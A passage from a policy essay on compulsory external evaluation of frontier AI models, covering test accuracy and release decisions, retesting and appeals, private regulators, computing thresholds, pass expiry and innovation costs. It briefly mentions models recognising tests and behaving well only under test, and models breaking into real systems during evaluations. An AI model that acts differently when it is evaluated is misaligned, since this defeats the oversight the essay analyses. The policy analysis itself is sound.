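Without a test, releasing every model causes a loss of 200 × 50 = 10,000, and holding every model back also causes a loss of 10,000, so the regulator has no reason to prefer either policy. It should hold a model back only if the risk that it is dangerous is above 2%, because at 2% the expected loss from releasing it is 2% × 50 = 1, the same as the loss from holding it back.

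Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total | Chance that a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 160 | 980 | 1,140 | 14% |
| Pass | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 | 0.45% |

If the regulator holds back every model that fails and releases the rest, the total cost is 1,140 + (40 × 50) = 3,140, or 0.314 per model. That is less than a third of the cost without a test.

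Yet 86% of the models that failed are safe, so a developer is right to say that its failed model is probably harmless. The regulator is still right to hold the model back, because a 14% risk of losing 50 is much worse than a certain loss of 1. Most of the remaining loss, 2,000 of the 3,140, comes from the 40 dangerous models that passed, and a liability safe harbour would protect their developers.

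If the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, perhaps because of weak elicitation, the average loss per model rises to 0.804. The regulator still holds back 980 safe models but now lets 140 dangerous ones be released.

The right decision also depends on how bad a dangerous release would be. With the better test, the results should change the regulator's decisions only if a dangerous release does between about 7 and 221 times as much harm as holding a model back. Below that range, the regulator should release even models that fail, and above it, the regulator should hold back even models that pass. People who agree about a test's accuracy can therefore disagree about whether to release a model that passes, particularly if some of them fear a catastrophe that would kill millions.

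### Second tests, appeals and partial limits

Retesting the models that failed could clear safe ones. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, 226 of the 1,140 failed models would fail again and 914 would pass.

| Rule | Safe models held back | Dangerous models released | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back every model that fails | 980 | 40 | 0.314 |
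| Test failed models again and release those that pass | 98 | 72 | 0.383 |
| Test failed models again and release those that pass, but with limits | 98 | 40 without limits, 32 with limits | 0.257 |

The second test clears 882 safe models that failed the first, but the second rule leads to a greater total loss. A model that has failed once and passed once still has a 3.5% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 2% threshold. A regulator should therefore not let a pass on the second test override a fail on the first unless the second test is clearly better.

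The third rule gives models with mixed results a limited release and keeps models that fail twice off the market. The developer might, for example, offer a model only to known customers, with its hacking abilities switched off. The developer of an open-weight model could offer it through an interface for a few months before publishing the weights. The table assumes that the limits cost 0.2 per model and prevent 90% of the harm.

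The calculation's assumption that the two tests are independent is optimistic. If a model recognises both tests and behaves well in each, the second result adds almost no information. The second test would be more useful if a different evaluator ran it with different methods.

Quick appeals help because much of the harm from a false alarm comes from delay. If delaying a safe model for a year counts as 1 unit of harm, an appeal that succeeds within a month reduces this to about 0.08. Clearing all 980 safe models within a month would avoid nearly 900 units of harm. But the developers of the 160 dangerous models would appeal too, and if the appeal body cleared more than about 18 of those, the appeals would do more harm than good. The reviewers need new evidence, such as logs of the failed test or a repeat of the disputed tasks.

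### Regulatory markets

Officials may lack the skill to design good tests or keep them up to date. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that the government decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators, either companies or non-profits, to work out how to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would set detailed requirements and check compliance.

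Competition could reduce how many useful models the system blocks, because a private regulator would attract more clients if its test failed fewer safe models. But it would also attract clients by failing fewer dangerous ones. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, each private regulator has to show that it achieves the outcomes the government sets, rather than compete on how well it protects the public. The government can suspend or revoke its licence if it does not achieve them.

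This works only if the government can measure the outcomes, which is hard when disasters are rare. Suppose a careful private regulator uses the better test in the worked example, a lax one uses the weaker test, and each approves 50 models. There is a 45% chance that the lax regulator approves no dangerous models, and a 20% chance that the careful one approves at least one. A government that judged them only on outcomes could easily punish the wrong one. It would learn more by giving both regulators models with planted flaws, like the hidden objective in the auditing game, and counting how many each found.

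*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of AI companies and private regulators to study which incentives work. It recommends that governments pay regulators by default but withhold payment when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour works less well, because companies adjust their behaviour to how hard regulators look. The recommended scheme depends on the government finding out what the regulators missed.

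Hadfield and Clark's model assumes that the government can make every company use a private regulator before releasing advanced AI. California's licensed organisations resemble these regulators, but using one is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes all of them can go without.

### Which models should face testing?

Testing every model would be a mistake even if tests were free. If only 0.2% of small models are dangerous and the regulator uses the better test, 1,014 out of 10,000 small models would fail, but only 16 of those would be dangerous. Holding back every model that failed would result in a total loss of 1,214, compared with 1,000 for releasing everything untested. The law therefore needs a trigger that selects models with a reasonable chance of being dangerous.

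| Trigger | When officials can check it | What it misses | Effect on small developers | Effect on open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Dangerous models that took little computing power, including modified ones | Exempts nearly all | Covers only the largest |
| Revenue | When the company reports its accounts | Well-funded companies with few sales | Exempts nearly all | May exempt companies that give powerful models away |
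| Measured ability | After testing | Abilities that the test did not bring out | Everyone has to run at least one test | Covers open and closed models alike |

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he questioned whether a threshold should depend on cost and computing power or on a system's actual risks. Measured ability is closer to actual risk than cost or computing power is, but Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Computing power gives officials an early warning. A threshold based on it also spares small developers, since only a few companies can afford the largest training runs.

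The two measures work best in sequence. A regulator can use computing power to decide which developers must have their models tested, then use the results to decide what else those developers must do. This reduces developers' temptation to test badly, because they cannot avoid testing by claiming that their models are weak. The regulator would still need the power to require testing of a smaller model that showed unusual ability, as the European Commission can.

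Any computing threshold will go out of date. Belfield supports using one on the assumption that progress will continue to depend heavily on computing power, and he accepts that better training methods would weaken his case. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend letting policymakers replace the measure itself as well as change the number.

A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, but it does show whether the developer can afford an evaluation. Revenue is therefore a better basis for deciding who pays than for deciding whose models need testing. If a small company trains a model that could help attackers, paying for the test from a pooled fund instead of charging the company would protect both the company and the public. This matters especially for open-weight developers, which may earn little from a model that millions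 of people download.

### When should a pass expire?

A pass applies to one version of a model with particular safeguards and tools, and reflects what evaluators knew at the time. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as company governance, at regular intervals, and using automatic tools to monitor fast-changing ones, such as the behaviour of a public product. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review.

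Cancelling a pass after every small change would be impractical. If a developer updates its model every two weeks and a full evaluation takes 20 business days, each pass would be out of date before the evaluators finished. The worked example suggests a way to limit how many updates a pass covers. A model that passed the better test has a 0.45% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator should release models up to a 2% risk. If each minor update added 0.1 percentage points to the risk, the pass would hold for 15 updates. A pass on the weaker test leaves a risk of about 1.6% and would hold for only four, so passes on less reliable tests should expire sooner.

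Nobody can measure the risk of each update so precisely, but some events are reasonable grounds for ending a pass early:

- The developer trains the model substantially further, removes a safeguard or gives the model powerful new tools.
- Someone finds a jailbreak or a better elicitation method that the evaluators did not try.
- The test questions leak, or the evaluators discover errors that could have changed the result.
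- The model causes a serious incident of a kind that the test should have predicted.

If a certificate expired on a fixed date, perhaps a year after the test, retesting would catch changes that nobody reported. Early drafts of SB 813 would have required certifiers to specify how long a certificate lasted and which updates called for a new one. The enacted law has no such provision because it does not create certificates for models.

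When a model's passing result expires, the regulator should normally set a deadline for a new test and, if necessary, temporarily limit the riskiest uses. Shutting the model down immediately would punish customers when there may be nothing wrong with the model. Expiry cannot affect copies of an open-weight model on private computers, but the regulator can tell companies that host the model to add safeguards and require the developer to arrange a new test before releasing a successor.

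## Does compulsory evaluation slow innovation?

No government has required outside evaluation of frontier models for long enough to show whether it slows developers down. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and its code of practice lets developers skip outside evaluation in some cases. Both sides therefore rely on cost estimates, comparisons with other industries and a few events in 2026.

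A rule that delays a model's release does not necessarily delay research on the next one. The Observer opinion article *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I.* (2026) compares AI companies to drug companies, which keep inventing compounds while safety tests delay their sale. But delaying a release could still slow that research, because developers pay for new models partly with income from existing ones.

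### The case that it does

The most common complaint about compulsory evaluation is delay, and this concern shaped American policy. The White House planned to sign its order on voluntary reviews on 21 May 2026 but postponed the ceremony over worries about competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the order Trump signed on 2 June used a 30-day review because officials feared that a longer one might slow American innovation.

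The administration's stated aim was to lead the world "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order expressly gives agencies no authority to require a licence or clearance for AI models. NOTUS quotes Trump as refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

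The second complaint is about fixed costs. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that small firms struggle most with complicated rules, and quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models. But he also wanted CAISI and its parent agency to oversee the safety of those models, with more money and authority if necessary. He objects more to state mandates and rules that assume guilt in advance than to testing itself.

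Developers also fear for their trade secrets. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports their argument that no contract can fully protect model weights once an outsider has them. The same article describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 30 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, warned that restricting open-weight models would leave AI in the hands of a few closed developers. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Meta has released several, so both have a commercial interest in the argument. The worry is still reasonable, because a developer that gives its model away has less income to pay for tests.

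The last complaint is that a review can become a licence without a new law. After the administration refused to publish its framework, Thierer told Semafor that it was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but pointed to its classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and its government-managed review period. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) had warned in May that even a system short of formal licensing would leave developers unsure how far officials could influence a release.

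Opponents of licensing also fear political retaliation and weaker competition. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, thinks an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, would probably punish companies that the government disliked. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that licences reduce the number of competitors and push the remaining ones towards similar products. It cites OpenAI's Sam Altman, who asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023, and suggests that established firms may like regulation because it keeps rivals out.

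In June 2026, an order made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. These events support the fear of informal licensing, but they happened without any compulsory evaluation. Ramzanali and Lenhart conclude that Congress should create an expert agency with published testing rules. The absence of a testing law does not guarantee a quick release, and a developer may find published rules easier to plan around than a sudden order.

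### The case that it need not

Brundage and colleagues argue that a lack of outside scrutiny already slows the adoption of AI, because customers hesitate to use it where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital that cannot judge a model's safety may not buy it. A writer in Observer makes a similar point about "enterprise grade" software, which large organisations bought with confidence because others had tested it thoroughly. This is plausible, but neither source measures how many customers are waiting for a better test. Many contributors to the audit proposal also work for organisations that would carry out the audits.

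One recognised test could also replace many private ones. Suppose 300 corporate customers each spend $15,000 checking the same model, or $4.5 million in all. If they accepted one outside evaluation that cost $500,000, and each spent $1,000 reading it, the total would be $800,000. The saving disappears if customers don't trust the result or need to know something else. A bank choosing a model for its call centre cares about wrong answers and leaked data, and a test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons doesn't measure either. The saving also shrinks if California, New York and the EU each require a different test. Thierer's complaint about conflicting state rules is also an argument for one test that everyone recognises.

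Faults are often easier to fix before release, when no customer depends on the model. Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks in 2026 after its models had broken into real systems, which shows how long a fault found late can delay development. However, those break-ins, like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, happened during evaluations. More testing would have found more faults early, but badly contained testing also caused the delay.

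The worry about trade secrets seems the easiest to reduce. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. In August 2026 Google DeepMind tried a technical solution with Singapore's AI safety institute and other partners, including Brundage's institute, AVERI. According to Mills, the evaluators' questions and the model's weights were put into a secure enclave, where neither side could read the other's data, and only the results came out. The pilot used one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the method does not help with audits of documents and staff decisions.

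Evaluation can be part of a plan to increase open releases. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes to let American developers cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The plan assumes that predictable evaluations can fit a regular release schedule, but nobody has tried it.

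### What evaluation costs

The EU's code of practice does not estimate the cost of compliance. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it acknowledges only that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The nearest estimate is in the 2023 *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It estimated the cost of complying with the toughest draft of the AI Act then under negotiation. It used San Francisco salaries, assumed five extra staff for at least three months, and allowed for a model that failed its first outside evaluation and needed a second.

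| Calculations used in training | Investment in the model | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

The Future Society concluded that the cost was negligible and would not hinder innovation. But the figures are assumptions, because no company had trained a model with 10^26 calculations at the time, and the existing evaluators were academics and non-profits that did not charge market prices.

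The estimate also leaves out delay, which could cost far more than the evaluation. If a model would bring in an extra €80 million a month until rivals catch up, a month's delay would cost its developer €80 million, more than 50 times the €1.4 million compliance bill for the largest model in the table. An independent evaluation under the AEF-1 standard often needs 20 business days, or about a month. If the evaluators work alongside the developer's own staff before release, however, the extra delay could be close to zero. If every rival faces the same wait, each loses less, but foreign developers outside the law would gain.

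Few people have tried to measure the cost of delay. Mills reports a survey, commissioned by the trade association ACT, which estimated that launches delayed by regulation cost each European or British start-up €94,000 to €322,000 a year. ACT campaigns against such rules, and the survey covered regulation in general rather than evaluation.

The computing for a standard test is cheap by comparison. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of more than $2,200 for one pass of a single long benchmark with the most expensive model it lists. Running the first set fifty times while evaluators adjust their methods would cost about $40,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes rising costs as prohibitive for independent and academic testers, so these costs limit who can evaluate more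 than they burden the largest developers.

Embedded evaluation is far more expensive. If Anthropic and Accenture each spread their promised $1 billion evenly over five years, they will together spend $400 million a year, about a thousand times the highest estimate for one outside evaluation in the table. A cost estimate for evaluation therefore needs to specify which kind it covers.

Critics of the AI Act often cite a much higher share, 17% of development costs. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) traces this figure to a 2021 study and also reports that one assessment costs €7,500 and takes two and a half days. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives a cost of up to €400,000. These numbers mainly describe high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, for which Germany's statistical office estimated costs of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards. A bill of €400,000 is 17% of a €2.4 million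 project but 0.02% of a €2 billion one, which supports Thierer's point about small firms.

The public cost figures for SB 53 cover only the state's spending. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected the Department of Justice to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff. Lawmakers later dropped the audit requirement from the bill, so experience with the law will show the cost of disclosure but not of evaluation.

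In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) expects American AI rules to cost businesses billions of dollars, but he bases this on privacy and reporting rules, not evaluation requirements.

### Evidence from finance, data protection and medical devices

In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox, where firms test new financial products on real customers under supervision. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche studied it in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2020). The regulator admitted firms in successive groups, so the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with similar firms outside it. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any rose by half. The researchers think this was because investors learned more about the firms and worried less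 about regulation.

This is the best evidence that outside scrutiny can help a young company. But firms volunteered for the sandbox and the regulator chose among them, so some of the gain may reflect that selection. The study also measures funding, which is only a step towards new products. Its findings apply fairly well to a voluntary scheme like California's SB 813, but poorly to a test that developers must undergo.

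Since May 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied to almost everyone who handles Europeans' personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) found that weekly investment deals for technology start-ups in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to those in the United States.

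Both studies suggest that a broad rule with fixed costs can deter small firms. The app study relies mainly on timing, because apps sell worldwide and few escaped the law, and it does not estimate the value of the privacy users gained. Its findings apply most directly to a rule requiring every AI start-up to buy an evaluation. They are much less informative about a rule for the few companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, though those companies' decisions affect thousands of smaller firms that build on their models.

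Medical device regulation is the closest analogy to requiring approval of AI models before release. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first device of a new kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the FDA's approval process than the next one. She estimated the cost of such a delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to introduce the first device of a new kind. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approval became considerably faster once the FDA published objective guidelines.

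Frontier AI developers are in a position similar to the pioneer's, since evaluators have few settled methods and each new model may raise a new problem. Stern's result suggests that publishing criteria could save more time than shortening the review period, which is a point against the White House's secret framework.

Parker Rogers's working paper *Regulating the Innovators* studies types of medical device that the FDA moved into less strict categories. Compared with other types, they attracted more new technology and more new firms, and deaths and serious injuries from defects did not measurably rise. However, the FDA presumably chose types with reassuring safety records, so the findings support relaxing a test after years of experience, which frontier AI does not yet have.

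Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020) compared heart stents in Europe, which approved them sooner, with those in the United States, which required more evidence. They estimated that the American level of testing was close to the one that gave the greatest overall benefit, because better information about quality made up for much of the loss from delay.

AI differs from stents in ways that limit how well all three device studies apply to it. Carpenter (2024) lists the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about its harms among the reasons approval rules are a poor fit for frontier AI. A developer may also update a model every few weeks, while a stent stays the same. Doctors choose stents for patients who bear the risk, so they have a reason to prefer stents with good test results, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack usually have no say in which model anyone buys.

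### What would settle the question

None of this is direct evidence about compulsory AI evaluation. The closest evidence comes from voluntary evaluation. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, in a year when the company opened its systems to several outside evaluators. This shows only that some evaluation is compatible with fast progress at a rich company that agreed to it.

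Better data would not be hard to collect, and a law could require developers and evaluators to supply much of it:

- The dates on which each model was ready, its evaluation began and ended, and customers got access, with a note of any other work still under way.
- What each evaluation cost, including the time of the developer's own staff.
- The faults that evaluators found, and what it took to fix them before and after release.
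- Release dates for the same model inside and outside the EU, before and after August 2026.
- The number of models trained with just under the threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 calculations, which would suggest that developers were avoiding the rules.
- The number of open-weight releases each year, and the size of the companies behind them.
- How long business customers spend on their own checks when a recognised result is available.

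Comparisons between companies will be weak because there are so few frontier developers. A regulator could learn more by randomising updates within each company, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random. If six developers each made ten minor updates in a year, the regulator could randomly choose 30 of the 60 for a full outside evaluation before release and give the other 30 a brief check. The difference in time to release would measure the delay, and later incidents would give a rough idea of what the full evaluation caught. The regulator would have to exclude any update that might add a dangerous ability, so the experiment could not show how full evaluation affects the models that matter most.
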